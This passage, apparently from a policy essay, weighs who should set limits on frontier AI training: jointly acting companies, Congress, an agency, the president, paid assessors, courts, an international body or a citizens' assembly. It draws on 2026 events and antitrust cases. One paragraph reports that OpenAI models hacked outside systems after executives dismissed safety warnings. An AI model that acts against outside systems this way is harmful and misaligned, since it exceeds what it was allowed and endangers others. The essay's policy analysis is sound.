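*A Narrow Path* proposes a single international developer, which would concentrate power in another way because it could build models that nobody else may build. This is also hard to reconcile with the case for a ceiling, since a model too dangerous for a company to train would not become safe because an international body trained it. If the ceiling were low enough that crossing it was safe, other countries would ask why they could not cross it too. Aguirre's scheme could divide power more evenly by requiring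 signatures from several governments to keep a large group of chips running. But any government whose signature was essential could then shut down another country's AI services during a dispute unrelated to safety.

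## Who should set the limit

Setting a limit involves three decisions that people often treat as one. The first is how much risk to accept, which is a value judgment. The second is which limit keeps the risk to that level, which is a technical question. The third is when to change the limit, and it sometimes has to be made within weeks. Developers know the models best, but they have the weakest claim to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide that but act slowly.

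### Why the decisions should be separate

Suppose two officials disagree about whether to allow a model because one puts its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 100,000. Better evidence could settle their disagreement. Now suppose they both put the chance at one in 10,000, but only one of them finds that acceptable. No experiment will settle this dispute, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make either official a better judge of what risk is acceptable.

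If the limit is a single number, such as the loss in Pachocki's proposal for common limits, a critic can't tell from the number alone whether a company believes its models are safe or is willing to take more risk.

A limit on training compute has to be updated quickly because algorithms keep improving. If methods improve sixfold a year, a fixed limit becomes twice as loose in less than five months. A body that meets once a year can decide how much risk to accept, but it can't keep the limit up to date.

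The table gives rough ratings of the bodies that might decide.

| Body | Knowledge of the models | Time to act | Independence from developers | Authority to accept risk for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies acting jointly | Best | Days to weeks | None | None |
| Legislature | Poor | A year or more | Fair, despite lobbying | Best |
| Agency with a statute | Fair, better with access | Months | Fair | Comes from the legislature |
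| President without a new statute | Fair | Days | Varies | Disputed |
| Independent assessors | Good, with access | Weeks | Depends on who pays | None |
| Courts | Poor | Months to years | Good | Only to apply the law |
| International body | Fair, with inspections | Years to create | Good | Only what governments grant |
| Citizens' assembly | Poor at first | Months | Good | Good as an adviser |

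### What companies have done by themselves

Anthropic has shown how quickly a company can act. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two steps in November. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

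Anthropic could drop both measures as quickly as it adopted them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a company acting alone is unlikely to wait much longer. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since one company that defects can put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

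The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies mainly on self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that asks each company for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent supervision by its board. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, said it was only "a start".

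On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the four goals limits how capable a model may be.

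On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company knew enough to act but lacked the independence to do so. An internal safety team would not have fixed that unless it could overrule the executives.

### Whether rivals may agree on a limit

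Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes developers will agree to common limits. Such an agreement could break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that promised not to build products better than an agreed standard would be restraining trade.

Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A European case is closer to a limit on AI models. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust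 beyond what the law required. That agreement left the air dirtier, whereas an AI limit is meant to prevent harm. A court might therefore be more lenient toward an AI limit, but company lawyers could not promise this in advance.

Companies have options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can adopt a limit independently, as Anthropic did with its waiting period, and they can lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favorable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection because it gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements made under government supervision, provided they follow the act's procedures. A statute that set the limit would be simplest, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each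 other.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would take the final decision away from companies like his. A company would have to assess the risk each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or outside testers they license would test the model for dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would work inside each company.

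The government could block a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

Under the outline, a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. A separate principle calls for moderating how fast capability advances across the industry. Amodei considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable.

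The outline assigns the technical work sensibly, but "unacceptable risk" still needs a definition. If the statute doesn't define it, agency staff will have to decide how much risk the public should bear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because Anthropic's strategy depends on it. This is a good reason for someone else to define the term, even if he is right.

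### Legislatures and agencies

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk to accept, but legislatures have been the slowest to act. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The 2026 Senate talks were slow. Stan reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, canceled a session to amend and vote on the bill before the August recess, and that in September the senators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but one political scientist whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

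Legislatures can avoid some of this delay by delegating to an agency. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A cap on the most capable models would probably be such a decision, so Congress would have to state that the agency may stop a model, and it should preferably specify how much risk justifies doing so.

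The Commerce Department already has some of the technical knowledge. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions of their models, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The department's independence is more doubtful because it also promotes American exports. In February 2026, one of its under secretaries joined the delegation that advertised American AI in India. Nuclear power once had the same conflict, with a single commission that both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress split the commission in 1974, and the regulatory half became the NRC.

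An agency can also be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took three years to turn its 1983 safety goals into a final policy, even though it was choosing the acceptable level of risk itself.

### The government's use of export controls in June 2026

A president can act much faster than an agency that has to write rules. On 2 June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licenses. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. Mowshowitz covered the episode in *AI #173* under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment".

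OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the law and national security publication Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the result was a licensing system in practice. The main problem is that developers and the public don't know the rules.

In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the review framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government saw an unusual danger in June or was applying a very low tolerance for risk. They also can't rule out a political motive. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the administration can't show that it would have treated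 a friendlier company the same way while the process is secret.

The government withdrew two of the most capable models in the world and allowed them back within three weeks, which shows that a temporary stop is feasible. A statute could let the government act as quickly while requiring it to give reasons that a judge could review. Stan reports that the Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

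### Who pays the assessors

Independent assessors can do the technical work if they have enough access, but auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, each plant hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

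The researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the assessors. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Rechecking the assessments would be harder than rechecking pollution readings, which is cheap and objective, because honest assessors may reach different estimates of catastrophic risk. Few people are qualified to make these estimates, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

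### Courts and international bodies

In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court to impose a limit. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

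Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes warnings from the companies' executives. It adds that by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

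The executives' warnings help show that the danger is foreseeable, but the plaintiffs face other obstacles. This law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear has not happened yet. The judge would also have to define "more capable". OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5 swap places depending on whether they are ranked by pretraining loss or by Anthropic's capability index, so the choice of measure could determine which models the court's order covered.

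A judge is independent of the developers but hears only the evidence the parties bring, and has no staff to adjust a limit every few months. Courts are better suited to checking whether an agency followed the law when it stopped a model or failed to stop one.

An international body could hold every country to the same limit, but governments would have to be willing to create it. In February 2026, the American delegation at a summit in India called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). All G20 members, including China, have since endorsed a nonbinding framework that encourages countries to avoid creating new AI regulators. Smaller-scale cooperation has gone further. Amodei's essay mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A treaty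 body would have to start with similarly narrow tasks and let governments decide how much risk to accept.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", having made a similar complaint about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, here by shielding the largest companies from competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before because it supports regulation.

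Regulatory duties with a fixed cost take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

A limit on research can protect the largest company or threaten it, depending on whether its smaller competitors are exempt. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for research, while a challenger has 20 and uses 18. If a law capped research at 15% of each company's compute, the leader would have 15 units for research and the challenger only three, so the challenger could no longer make up for its smaller size by concentrating on research. If the law exempted the challenger, the challenger would still have 18 units for research, more than the leader's 15.

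Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can go beyond, and says complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for one national rule and immunity from liability. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about both state laws and lawsuits.

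A company can sincerely want regulation and still favor the version that suits it. OpenAI proposed limits based on loss, while Anthropic preferred a capability index and published scores on its own version. An outside body should choose the measure and examine how it would affect each company. Self-regulation would not avoid capture, because the companies would set the standards directly. Sacks nevertheless praised the White House accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

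### What the public will accept

Surveys show broad support for caution, but a regulator can't derive a specific limit from them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Given a choice, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% named independent experts.

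The Future of Life Institute, which favors strict limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That group may include both people who want a mathematical proof, which nobody can provide, and people who would be satisfied with years of good test results.

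Both surveys predate the attacks and the resignations of 2026, so opinion may have hardened since then. Stanton quotes a public policy professor who says voters in the November elections sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". An election can show that people want stricter rules, but not what yearly risk they would accept, such as one in 10,000 or one in a million.

A citizens' assembly could get closer to an answer, because its members have time to learn what such numbers mean. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other questions. They heard experts and advocates over five weekends before recommending a change, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could compare a proposed level of risk with the risks people already accept from dams or reactors, and consider what people would gain by accepting it. Its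 members could not judge whether a given model met the standard, and its advice would depend partly on who chose the experts.

### One way to divide the work

The following arrangement, with invented numbers, gives each decision to the body best suited to it. Congress asks an assembly for advice and then passes a statute that sets the acceptable risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a million people at one in 10,000 per year. That limit applies to all frontier developers combined. An agency outside the Commerce Department divides it equally among five developers, so each may contribute a risk of one in 50,000.

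The agency also makes the technical decision. For each new model, it assigns three licensed assessors at random and pays them from a levy on developers. The assessors work inside the company, estimate the risk, and identify the level of capability at which the model would need more safeguards or have to be stopped.

The agency can tighten a limit within a day, but the order lapses after 90 days unless the agency publishes its reasons. Loosening a limit takes 60 days' notice. The rule is stricter for loosening because a mistaken release could be impossible to undo, while a mistaken stop delays progress by some months. A developer can always stop sooner, and courts can review whether the agency followed the statute. Congress reconsiders the acceptable risk every two years.

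The agency's decision can depend on how it combines the assessors' estimates. Suppose the three assessors put the yearly risk from a new model at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If the agency uses the median, one in 100,000, the risk is within the developer's share and the agency would allow the model. If it uses the average, about one in 3,000, the risk is far above the developer's share and the agency would stop the model.

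Disagreement on this scale is realistic, since published estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from a few percent to 75%. People who most fear a catastrophe will want the agency to give weight to the most worried assessor. Their opponents will object that one pessimist could then block every model. Adding assessors might not help, because they disagree about events that have never happened. Congress could specify in the statute how to combine the estimates, but legislators would probably know which rule would stop the next model and would vote accordingly.
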